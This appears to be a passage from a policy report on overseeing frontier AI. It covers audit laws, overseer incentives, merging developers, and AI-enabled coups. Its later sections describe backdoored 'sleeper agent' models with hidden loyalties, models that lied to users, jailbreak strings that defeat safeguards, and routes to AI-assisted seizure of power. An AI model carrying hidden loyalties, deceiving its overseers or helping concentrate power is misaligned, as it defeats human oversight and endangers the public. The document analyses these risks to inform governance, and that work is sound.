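Three state laws from 2026 each contain part of such a scheme. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) makes audits compulsory. In California, the state will recognise qualified auditors under *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), and *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) creates a register of auditors.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
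|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | A state agency, and auditors it designates | Anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with California law |
| Main requirement | An independent audit every year | Criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" | Registration and rules on independence |
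| From when | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, if later | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |
| Who hires the auditor | The developer | The developer, if it wants an audit | The company that needs the audit |
| Legal protection for an audited developer | None | The audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm, but does not settle it | None |

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that neither California nor New York requires independent audits of frontier developers. Illinois auditors will assess a developer's internal controls and whether it has followed its own safety plan. A developer with a vague plan can therefore pass the audit easily, as with the House's June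 draft.

The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require it to read them on the premises and forbid notes and copies. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish it with any redactions needed to protect trade secrets or security. State officials can ask for a copy, but the developer may make the same kinds of redactions in it. A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own plan faces a fine of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a later violation. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, $1 million is 0.005% of a year's sales.

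Illinois forbids a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. But the state does not license the auditors, so a developer that dislikes this year's report can hire a different auditor next year.

California has done roughly the reverse. Under SB 813, its Government Operations Agency will set criteria for auditors' expertise and independence, and procedures for suspending auditors that fall short. Developers don't have to hire an auditor, and Senator Jerry McNerney's office, which announced the signing of his bill, calls the framework voluntary. The agency must also consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so developers will have a say in who is qualified to audit them.

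AB 1405 requires auditors to register but does not test their competence. They must describe their methods and list any certifications. They may not audit their own work, or assign anyone who worked for the client on the same matter in the previous 12 months. Auditors' employees may report misconduct without retaliation, and the state can remove an auditor from the register. An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for a year after the audit. The final law only bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit, so an auditor can still hope for an offer afterwards.

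The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. Its witness argued that AI auditing has no objective standards yet, so a register would encourage uneven or poor audits and make people distrust them, Citizen Portal reports. This is a fair criticism of registration alone. SB 813 partly addresses it by requiring the agency to develop criteria, but these will have to be based on a young and unsettled science.

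Together, the two states have most of the second and third steps of Hadfield and Clark's scheme. California will recognise overseers, though hiring one is optional. Illinois requires audits, but the auditors don't need a licence. Neither state sets a minimum safety level for models or has officials repeat the auditors' tests to check the results.

### Legal protection as a reward

A voluntary system needs to give developers a reason to join. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes competing private bodies and would reward developers that join one with protection from some lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. This is a safe harbour, meaning that the law protects a company from liability if it meets defined conditions. According to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, an earlier version of SB 813 might also have protected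 developers from liability when someone sued over a certified model, but the legislature dropped that protection. A later draft, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed, would have set up a state commission to publish minimum and advanced safety standards, but that plan was also dropped.

A safe harbour could persuade developers to accept checks that no legislature is ready to impose, but it also makes lenient overseers more attractive. If a certificate can defeat a $500 million lawsuit, a developer will pay a great deal for one that is easy to get. Once certified, the developer has less reason to worry about harm the overseer missed, and Choi and colleagues would rely on that worry to prevent premature releases. The final California rule is safer because a court can consider how good the audit was, but it gives developers little reason to volunteer.

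### Evaluators inside the companies

Yearly audits are too slow when companies release new models every few months. Embedded evaluators would work inside a developer all year, with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic promised in September 2026 to admit them, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The evaluators could follow a training run as it happened and see how staff used a model before its release, whereas a yearly auditor would have to reconstruct both from records.

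METR and Redwood Research's pilot review of OpenAI's systems shows that outsiders can find serious weaknesses. Evaluators also need enough access to check the fixes. METR and Redwood had not yet checked them when they announced their findings.

Outside evaluators may also depend on the company they evaluate for money and tools. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 worth of computing credits that OpenAI provided free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*. The model METR used came from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. This does not show that METR went easy on OpenAI, and its report embarrassed the company. But when an investigator needs this much free computing, the company that provides it can limit what the investigator does.

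Banking shows that oversight can fail even when overseers have a legal right to be inside a company. Federal examiners have worked inside the largest American banks for decades. About 65 of them were at JPMorgan in 2012, when traders in its London office lost more than $6 billion. A Senate investigation later found that the bank had kept information from its regulator. In 2009, the finance professor David Beim had studied supervision for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and found examiners too deferential to the banks they relied on for information.

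AI evaluators would face the same pressures with less protection, because companies give them access voluntarily and can withdraw it. A law could give them a right to continued access, and rotating them between companies would make them less likely to identify with one. They would also need the right to report a danger to the authorities without asking the developer first.

### Industry bodies with a regulator behind them

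The developers are also planning their own standards body. It could draw on the engineers who know the models best, and could revise a test much faster than Congress can amend a law. The outside auditors in the White House accord will also need a standard to work from. But companies' own engineers often write the standards those companies will use, and the public may not be able to read them. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for fourteen international AI standards, under a licence that forbade them to share copies.

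American finance has had strong self-regulation for decades. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes rules for brokerage firms, inspects them and punishes violations. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join, so expulsion puts a firm out of that business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not use a fast-track procedure to expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A private AI overseer with the power to shut a developer out of the market could expect a similar legal challenge.

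FINRA can fail even with government backing. Bernard Madoff, who had served on the board of FINRA's predecessor, ran an enormous investment fraud that neither FINRA nor the SEC uncovered before he confessed in 2008.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has less formal power and cannot close a plant. The industry created it in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its inspectors grade each plant, and the chief executives hear the grades in front of their peers. A bad grade can also raise a plant's insurance premiums. Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), explains that the operators accepted this because they believed another serious accident anywhere could turn the public against every reactor in the country.

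Even so, INPO sometimes needed the government to act. It criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The owner's top executives left the following year, after further criticism from INPO.

An AI standards body would start without these advantages. No law would require developers to join, and a developer that left could keep selling its models. A disaster at one company might well bring harsh rules for all, so AI developers have some interest in each other's safety, as nuclear operators do. But most nuclear operators in INPO's early years were utilities with regional monopolies, so they could tell each other about their mistakes without losing customers. A frontier developer that shares its mistakes may help its closest rival.

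### How competition makes overseers lenient

The greatest danger in a market for oversight is that developers choose the least demanding overseer. Suppose a new model would earn $100 million a month, and a strict overseer would delay it by two months while a lenient one would approve it at once. Hiring the lenient overseer saves the developer $200 million, so a difference of a few million in fees hardly matters. If one developer does this, its competitors fall behind unless they do the same. Overseers then compete for customers by approving models quickly.

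This happened before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks that sold mortgage-backed securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities, and could take their business elsewhere if they disliked a rating. Hadfield and Clark cite the agencies' failure as a warning, but blame it mainly on the lack of government oversight and the agencies' protection from liability for their mistakes.

Vehicle testing provides more direct evidence. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel, 2013) analysed about 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 facilities in New York State, where private garages check whether cars meet pollution limits. Garages with more competitors nearby passed a considerably higher share of cars. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed, which helps explain the leniency. Drivers gain little from a strict test because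 other people breathe most of the pollution.

Competitors were not assigned to garages at random, so differences between neighbourhoods could explain part of the pattern. The state also limited what garages could charge, which left them fewer honest ways to attract customers. In AI, fees may be too small to affect which overseer a developer chooses, which would have much the same effect. A garage with thousands of customers also loses little when one leaves, while an AI overseer with two clients has far more to lose if it fails one of them in an inspection.

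AI overseers could be more honest than garages because they would publish at least part of their reports, journalists and rival overseers would look for mistakes, and a developer suffers some of the harm from its own accidents. But competition seems to have influenced the results of emissions tests even though a machine produces the number. An auditor deciding whether a developer's precautions are adequate has much more room to be generous.

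### What made auditors honest in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the private auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment at 473 plants. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers made several changes at once:

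- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements soon after the auditors' visits.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit on particles in the air. When the engineers repeated the measurements, they found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that the auditors made them up.

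Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a limit. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring better auditors. The plants reduced their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average. The worst polluters made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator was most likely to punish them. Gujarat later adopted random assignment as its normal practice.

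The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. It is still good evidence against relying on the rule in the Illinois and California laws that an auditor's fee may not depend on its findings. Even under that rule, a client can influence an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year.

Copying the method in AI would be harder because two competent teams may disagree about whether a model is dangerous, whereas an engineer can check a reading of a chimney's smoke by measuring it again. Random assignment would also let an unfamiliar firm see a developer's most valuable secrets, so the draw would have to be limited to auditors with good security.

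### A central body that assigns, pays or checks

Competition among overseers can improve their methods and lower their prices, but a central body is needed to remove the reward for leniency. That body could assign overseers to developers, pay the overseers itself, or repeat some of their tests, though doing all three would be safest.

Central payment would be a fairly small step in Illinois. The state will already charge each large developer a share of the cost of running its law, so legislators could collect audit fees the same way and let a state agency hire the auditors. Developers would still pay for the audits but could no longer dismiss an auditor for being strict.

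Officials can deter false approvals by repeating some of an overseer's tests, if the overseer expects to lose more from a false approval than it gains. Suppose keeping a client is worth $5 million to an overseer, its licence is worth $30 million in future profits, and officials revoke the licence whenever they find a false approval. If they repeat one test in five, a false approval costs the overseer $6 million in future profits on average, which is more than the client is worth. If they repeat only one in ten, the average loss is $3 million, and the overseer gains by lying. An overseer earns much less from a hasty release than the developer does, so it is easier to deter. But a developer that stands to gain $200 million could secretly cover the overseer's loss, for instance with a generous consulting contract, so officials would also have to watch for such payments.

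This arrangement centralises part of the checking, and whoever runs the central body could misuse it by sending the harshest auditor to a company that had offended the government. A public lottery among qualified auditors would make that harder. Repeating the tests requires more trust, because the officials need access to every developer's models and enough skill to catch an expert's mistake. Hadfield and Clark admit that governments would still have to recruit technical experts and fund oversight, but they hope this would take fewer people than having officials do all the testing.

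## Merging developers into a single project

Auditors and regulators try to restrain several competing developers. A single project would replace those developers with one.

Merging AI developers into a single project is now a political demand as well as a research topic. In October 2026, the journalist Spencer Ackerman argued in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* that oligarchs should not control a technology he compares to a weapon of mass destruction. Adam Thierer had argued against government control that June in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*. He observes that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management or public ownership.

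Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar examined the case in detail in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), published by the research organisation Forethought. They define centralising as merging all the Western projects that aim at AGI, or closing all but the leading one. Only one project would then do pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text and other data. Either route would need the American government's help, though not necessarily nationalisation.

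### What a merger would gain

Davidson and Hadshar think a merger might not reduce domestic racing by much, even though the merged developer would have no domestic rivals. Teams inside the project may still race each other, and the realistic alternative to a merger is several regulated companies, not an unrestrained race. A merger would also end the kinds of competition that help safety. Rivals look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to appear responsible, and may win customers with a safer product.

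Pooling computing power could give the project a long lead over foreign developers. If four equal labs combined their computers, a foreign rival the size of one of them would have a quarter of the project's computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power needed for a given capability halves every eight months. At that rate, the rival would need about 16 months of better training methods to catch up. The project could use that time to test its models and fix any problems it found. But the project would have to speed up first to gain that lead, and its leaders might not slow down afterwards, especially if they had justified the merger as a way to beat China.

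A single project would also be easier to pause. If a model showed signs of deceiving its developers, the project could investigate before continuing, without worrying that a domestic competitor would overtake it. Fewer people would have to agree to a pause. A commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's post made this point, but added that a government could also stop several projects fairly easily if it already regulated them closely. And if the leaders of the only project misjudged a warning, no other developer would be there to take it more seriously.

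### Fewer places to steal from

A merger might also make a model's weights harder to steal. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, have defined five levels of security for weights, and the top two are meant to resist attacks by states. No company had reached even the third level in 2024, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024).

One argument for fewer projects is that each extra project gives hackers another target. In a hypothetical example from the discussion of Davidson and Hadshar's post, a hacker has a 50% chance of breaking into a single project. If there are three projects with independent defences of the same quality, the chance of at least one theft is 87.5%. Even if the hacker has to divide the effort, so that each attack succeeds only a third of the time, the chance is about 70%. Three projects would be as safe as one only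 if each kept the hacker's chance down to about 21%. The example illustrates why the company with the weakest security matters so much when all the companies have similar models.

Davidson and Hadshar accept that one project would probably be harder to steal from, but they think the important question is whether each project is secure enough. They expect that the American government could bring between two and five projects up to the fourth security level, perhaps the fifth. A merger could also provoke earlier and more serious attacks, because it would show other governments how much the United States valued the technology. A national project might also have more employees who could leak secrets. For example, three labs with 100 employees each might be replaced by a project with 1,000.

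They conclude that the overall effect on theft is unclear, and that a merger would be more useful against weaker thieves than against a determined state. They also say they are not security experts, and their doubts about the size of a merged project depend on how the government would run it.

### Each project as another attempt

Another commenter made an argument for fewer projects that would hold even if nobody were racing. Developers cannot be sure in advance whether a new AI system will be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals they did not intend. Building one is therefore like drawing a ball from an urn that contains some bad balls. If each project has an independent chance *p* of building a dangerously misaligned system, the chance that at least one of *n* projects does so is

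1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* at 5%, the risk is 5% for one project, 14% for three and 26% for six.

The argument assumes one bad system is enough to cause a catastrophe, even if other developers have good ones. The commenter believes this because killing or threatening people is easier than protecting them. On this view, having a well-behaved AI three months before someone else builds a dangerous one would not help much.

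A reply that appears to be Davidson's takes the opposite view, that one good project could rescue the rest. That project might find a reliable way to align AI and share it, produce convincing experimental evidence that ordinary training methods lead models to seek power, or show that careful development can be profitable, which would leave other companies no excuse for not doing the same. He would rather have five projects, two of which had solved alignment, than a single project with a two-in-five chance of solving it.

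The same formula can therefore support either side, depending on whether the best project or the worst one determines the outcome. If each of five projects independently has a 40% chance of finding a solution, and one solution is enough for everyone, the chance that at least one project succeeds is 92%. The first commenter doubted that companies would give valuable discoveries to competitors, and thought that fewer than 500 people might be able to check a proof that a system was aligned. Davidson answered that customers could rely on a regulator's judgment.

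The number of projects is also only a rough guide to the number of attempts. A single project that trains six generations of models makes six attempts, and if it tests each one badly, merging does little to reduce the risk. Leading labs use similar methods, so they may tend to succeed or fail together. If all six projects would fail whenever one did, the risk from all six would be 5%, the same as from one. A merger lowers the risk most reliably when the project examines each model thoroughly before training the next. A regulator could require several separate companies to do the same.

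Davidson tentatively thought that for the next few years one good project would help more than one bad project would harm, but that this could reverse once AI could design weapons capable of destroying the world. The commenters returned to the question after several companies released models that plainly lied to users, many of whom kept using them. Someone, apparently Davidson again, later replied that he had become more worried about racing. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also probably better than six.

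### Whether one project would be slower

Davidson and Hadshar list bureaucracy and reduced innovation as drawbacks of a merger. An early commenter, whom another participant identifies as John Wentworth, replied that they had missed the most important point in favour of merging, which is that centralisation would probably slow AI progress a great deal, and that anyone worried about catastrophe should welcome this.

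The historical evidence for this is mixed. The Manhattan Project was centralised and fast, but Wentworth argues that hardly anyone in the West had been working on an atomic bomb before it, so the project started the work instead of merging existing efforts. He considers nuclear fusion a better comparison. There were many fusion projects in the 1960s, and progress slowed after governments concentrated their money on tokamaks, large ring-shaped machines that confine hot gas with magnets. Another commenter replied that progress was slow because fusion is hard, and that today's start-ups depend on magnets, materials and computers that nobody had in the 1960s. However, one participant estimated that roughly half of recent fusion companies use designs other than the tokamak, many of them from the 1960s. This suggests that centralisation delayed some ideas, though it doesn't show that any of them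 would have worked.

A more direct reason to expect a slowdown is that the merged project might be badly managed. An AI project's speed depends on thousands of decisions about whom to hire, which experiments to run and how to fix failed training runs. When there are several companies, the best-run one sets the pace, but after a merger the pace depends on how well the single project is run. If it is run badly, it could progress more slowly than a well-run company with a tenth of its budget.

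Other commenters expected a merger to speed up AI development. The project would have more computing power, could charge monopoly prices, and could pay researchers less because they would have nowhere else to work at the frontier.

Even if the merger did slow development, the delay might do little for safety. In Gan's model, delay helps because safety research continues in the meantime. Bureaucracy that obstructs safety researchers as much as everyone else would waste much of that time. Davidson and Hadshar similarly say they don't favour slowness that also makes a project less competent. Supporters of a merger also have to decide whether they are counting on it to slow development or speed it up, since the case for pooling computers assumes that a single project can go faster than separate companies. Both arguments can hold only if the project's leaders can choose its speed and choose well.

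### A tentative verdict

Davidson and Hadshar think it is very unclear whether a merger would be good or bad. Their best guess is that it would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate too much power and its effects on safety would be modest. They warn against being confident that it would be good.

Their conclusion depends partly on how they compare the dangers. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10% and did not model how that risk trades off against the risk of concentrated power. Someone who thinks misalignment much more likely could accept most of their analysis and still favour a merger. They would also change their minds if the government could secure only one project, or could not restrain a race between several.

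They don't consider a merger inevitable either. Rising training costs favour fewer developers, but two can survive if the market's total revenue is more than twice what it costs to train a model. This is slightly too simple, because competition would lower prices and shrink that revenue. But Goldstein and Salib's comparison of OpenAI's revenue with the cost of training a leading model suggests there was room for several developers in 2025.

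### Three ways to run it

Davidson and Hadshar found that whether a single project was good or bad mattered more than whether there was one project or several. Belfield proposes a partnership between governments and companies. The philosopher William MacAskill outlines an international organisation in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). A third proposal, from the discussion of Davidson and Hadshar's post, would restrict the project to pre-training and safety work.

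| | Allied partnership | Intelsat for AGI | Pre-training project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who joins | The United States, allied democracies and leading technology companies | Nine founding countries; other countries and companies can buy shares | Not specified |
| Who decides | The American government, after consulting its partners | Member countries, in proportion to their shares | Not specified |
| Who gets access | Users in member countries, directly or through licensed organisations | Members, and other countries that give up frontier training | At least six companies, which sell to everyone else |
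| What happens to existing developers | They join, or work with older chips and smaller models | One or more build the AI under contract; the rest stop frontier training | They adapt the project's models and sell them |

Belfield compares his partnership to the programme that built the F-35 fighter, in which American allies share the costs and get technology and contracts in return. Members could include Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and some European countries, along with AI developers, chipmakers and cloud companies. The partnership would grow in five phases:

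1. Members agree on funding and order the next generation of AI chips in advance.
2. They build a cluster of computers, probably in the United States, and train one frontier model with thorough risk assessments.
3. If that works, they build a larger cluster and train a new model every year or two.
4. Chipmakers sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually only to the partnership, so other frontier developers have to join or fall behind.
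5. The partnership shares information with rival states, and perhaps admits their inspectors, to reassure them about its intentions.

Until the fourth phase creates a single project, the partnership is one more developer. It might still help if it put safety first, since Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that a project that does so could make private firms more cautious.

The American government would make the final decisions, but its allies could object or leave. Their objections would matter because the Netherlands makes the machines that print advanced chips and Taiwan makes most of the chips. Users in member countries could send requests to models running on the partnership's computers. Or the partnership could transfer the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each country, much as a uranium enrichment plant supplies power stations. That would be faster for users, but each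 copy would be another target for thieves, which would undo some of the security gained by merging.

MacAskill takes his model from Intelsat, an international consortium that began building a global network of communications satellites in the 1960s. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would own 52% of the organisation, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that had given up frontier training, whether or not they joined. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%, but companies would get no votes.

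A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to train into the AI and when to release it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The United States would therefore have to persuade at least five of the other eight founders. MacAskill's draft treaty leaves out the condition about founders. Without that condition, if companies bought the whole 23% and only countries' shares counted towards the total, the United States would have 52 of the 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could make even major decisions alone.

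The organisation would hire one or more existing developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Members would need its approval for any other training run above 10^27 operations, ten times California's threshold. Countries outside the organisation that followed the same limit would get cheap but restricted access to its models, and those that didn't would lose all AI-related trade with its members. The larger training runs would bring AGI sooner, but MacAskill accepts this because they would also give the project a big enough lead to stop and start. Hiring several developers would preserve some variety, but they might race each other for the next contract. MacAskill calls the proposal work in progress and its details almost certainly wrong.

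The pre-training project would have a much narrower job. It would pre-train models, assess whether they could cause a catastrophe, and do only the further training needed for those two tasks. At least six private companies would adapt the models, build products and sell access. The law would bar the project from selling products, lobbying or trying to influence public opinion. Companies would still compete on price and quality, but they could not compete by pre-training larger models.

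This division works only if most of the danger comes from pre-training. But the training on checkable problems that Goldstein and Salib emphasise comes after pre-training. If private companies did that work, much of the race would move to the stage the project did not control. If the project did it, the companies would have less to compete over. The project would also be allowed to train AI agents for its own research, so it would keep some of the most powerful systems for itself. By the proposal's own account, nobody has yet shown how to limit such a project's power reliably.

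### Money, law, staff and ideas

Buying the leading companies at market value would cost trillions of dollars, according to Belfield. The US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants to seize the companies and give their owners "$20 and bus fare", which courts would be very unlikely to accept as just compensation. Belfield's partnership avoids the purchase by leaving the companies in private hands and letting them profit from the project. But a company that could no longer buy the best chips would lose much of its value, and its shareholders might sue over the loss.

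Existing law gives the president limited power to merge AI developers. Belfield expects the government to rely mainly on the Defense Production Act, which is designed to make companies fill government orders before others, not to let officials run them. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. A compulsory merger would therefore probably need a new law. A voluntary merger of all the leading developers would probably need one as well, because antitrust law forbids mergers that substantially reduce competition.

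The Manhattan Project is a poor guide to these problems. According to Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer*, the American government started and oversaw the work on the bomb, and understood the science. With AI, it would have to take over a technology that private companies already understand better than it does. Belfield notes that for decades the government has had little interest in, or experience of, large nationalisations.

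A merged project would also need to keep the companies' staff. Many of them are paid partly in shares, whose value depends on their employer profiting from AI. To protect against foreign spies, the project might have to check employees' citizenship, ask about their finances and private lives, and require them to get permission to travel to conferences. Staff might have to leave their phones outside and work in small, windowless rooms without their usual software. Belfield expects such rules to hurt recruitment and slow research. Several leading companies would face the same problem if the government required the highest level of security from each. But a merged project would also leave researchers who disliked its managers with no other frontier employer. MacAskill thinks an international project would recruit more easily than a purely American one, because some researchers would not want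 to help one government dominate.

A merger could also reduce the variety of research. Belfield warns that a project might impose one approach to pre-training on everyone, with unintended consequences. If a neglected method would have made AI safer, no rival could demonstrate it at the frontier. A large project can deliberately preserve variety, as the Manhattan Project did when it tried several ways to enrich uranium at once and built two kinds of bomb. But its leaders chose which methods to fund, whereas separate companies can pursue an idea that everyone else has rejected.

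### Whether common rules could do the same

Several companies could achieve most of these gains if they all had to follow the same rules. In Gan's calculation, a common speed limit has the same effect on the incentive to rush as a merger. The government could set one security standard and help each company meet it. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that a central body could decide whether to approve each attempt to train a significantly more capable model, which would limit the number of risky attempts and let officials stop all of them at once.

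Rules would be harder to enforce because each company would still gain by secretly going faster than its rivals. Davidson and Hadshar also admit that auditors might struggle to check compliance with strict security standards. A merger removes the temptation to cheat domestic rivals and leaves one site to protect. It is also the only one of these arrangements that gives one project all the computing power, which matters most to people who think a large lead over foreign developers is essential.

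Those advantages are a reason to merge only if the government can run the project competently. Davidson and Hadshar point out that good regulation and a good single project both depend heavily on the same government, so if regulation fails, there is little reason to expect a single project to succeed. Officials could also start with security standards and approval of training runs, and merge the projects later if these failed. Splitting up a merged project would be harder, because its leaders would control the computers and employ the researchers that any new competitor needed.

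## The danger of control in few hands, and safeguards against it

The people running a country's only frontier AI project might use it to take control of the country. Many critics of a single project think this risk outweighs any safety benefit the project could bring. They call the general danger "power concentration", meaning that so few people come to hold political, economic or military control that others can no longer check it.

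### Why seizing power has taken many people

Until now, anyone taking over a government has needed a lot of help. In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and installed a nationalist official, Wolfgang Kapp, as chancellor. Senior civil servants refused to work for him, the central bank would not give him money, and a general strike cut off trains, electricity and water. He gave up after four days. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted an elite commando unit to storm the Russian parliament. The unit refused, and the coup collapsed within a day.

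Invented numbers can illustrate how much protection comes from a plot needing many people. Suppose it needs 100, any of them can stop it by refusing, and each has a 5% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the plot's chance of success is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only five people, the chance is 0.95^5, or about 77%. A large plot has better odds than 0.6% once it looks likely to succeed, because real soldiers and officials watch one another and many join whichever side they expect to win. But its leader still has to convince far more people than a leader who needs only five.

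The need for helpers also restrains leaders who are already in office. A president who wants to falsify an election or jail his opponents needs officials to do the paperwork and police to make the arrests. If AI systems could do those jobs, he would not need anyone's consent.

### Three routes to a coup

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways very capable AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy.

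Singular loyalty means that AI systems openly obey one leader. A head of state could gradually replace soldiers and officials with such systems, defending each purchase as a way to save money or lives. American soldiers swear to support the Constitution and have a duty to refuse clearly illegal orders. An AI system will refuse such orders only if its developers train it to, and a leader who writes the specifications can leave out that requirement.

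A model with hidden loyalties appears to serve its buyers but secretly serves someone else, such as the head of the project that built it. The armed forces could test such a model, find nothing wrong and install it in their weapons, and it could later take part in a coup. If it helps to build its successors, it could also pass the loyalty on to them. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe computer code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, which persisted most in the largest models. This behaviour is far simpler than planning a coup, but the result suggests that buyers cannot rely on training to remove a hidden loyalty.

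The third route is exclusive access, which requires no secret training. A few insiders keep the most capable models for themselves and use them to plan strategy, design weapons, break into computers and influence voters until nobody can stop them. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard (2023) explained in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that insiders have such an advantage because the public gets a narrow, controlled service, while people with the full model can retrain it, study how it works and use it for anything.

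A single project would make all three routes easier. Davidson and Hadshar point out in their earlier work for Forethought that rival developers are among the few outsiders with both the skill to detect a hidden loyalty and a reason to expose it. Rivalry also pushes companies to sell their best models quickly, whereas a single project could withhold them without losing customers. A president can also work much more closely with one project than with five, so the project and the government would become less independent of each other.

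Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers a more extreme case, in which the first project to build AGI can use it to improve AI very quickly. The project's lead might then grow until it could disarm every other military power, and whoever controlled the AI would in effect govern the world. A private company is less likely to get that far because its government has an army and can take the company over, while a government project has no higher domestic authority to stop it. Forethought still thinks a project led by several governments would be safer than a private one, because company boards are not designed to restrain political power and a chief executive with AGI might ignore the board. These conclusions are tentative and depend on a burst of progress whose speed nobody can predict.

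The argument that AI could make coups easier is weakest on physical force. AI can already write reports and computer code, but people still carry most of the weapons, and replacing them would take many robots. However, when Kapp tried to seize power in Germany in 1920, he had soldiers in Berlin and failed largely because officials and workers would not cooperate. Automating government offices, power stations and railways could remove that obstacle long before anyone automates the infantry.

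### Errors, copies and successors

A central body can also do great harm when nobody in it wants more power.

If one institution makes every decision, no other institution can catch its mistakes. West Germany allowed the sale of the sedative thalidomide in 1957, and Britain followed in 1958. In the United States, Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration kept asking for better evidence that it was safe, and she had still not approved it when doctors linked it to severe birth defects in 1961. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide, but very few of them were American. A single world regulator that shared West Germany's judgment would have allowed the drug everywhere. Having several regulators protects people best when the harm stays where the mistake was made. It would help less against an AI system that escaped from one country and spread through the internet.

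A flaw in a widely used product can cause failures in many places at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, disrupting airlines, hospitals and banks on the same day. If these organisations all relied on one AI model, a flaw in it could have a similar effect.

Having several developers reduces this danger but doesn't remove it, because their models can share weaknesses. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) describes how open-weight models were used to find strings of text that defeat a model's safeguards. The strings worked on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 almost 88% of the time, but on Anthropic's Claude 2 only about 2% of the time.

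A central body may also outlast the government that created it. Germany's constitution of 1919 let the president suspend civil liberties and rule by decree in an emergency. Friedrich Ebert, a Social Democrat, used this power to defend the new republic against uprisings. In February 1933, President Hindenburg used it at Hitler's request to suspend freedom of speech, the press and assembly, and the Nazis never restored them. Anyone designing an authority over AI should therefore consider how the worst government likely to inherit it could use it.

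These hazards also apply to a regulator that builds no models itself. Howard argues that a board licensing frontier models would be "potentially the most powerful group in the world", because it would decide who may build them. That seems exaggerated for a board that owns no models and answers to courts. But a government that inherited the board could license only loyal companies, and so gain much of the power of a single project without running one.

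### How experts rank the danger

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which took place between September and November 2025. For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the collapse of democracy worldwide.

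| Risk | Average severity out of 5 | Chance of catastrophe within five years (95% interval) | Chance if governments and organisations take cost-effective precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
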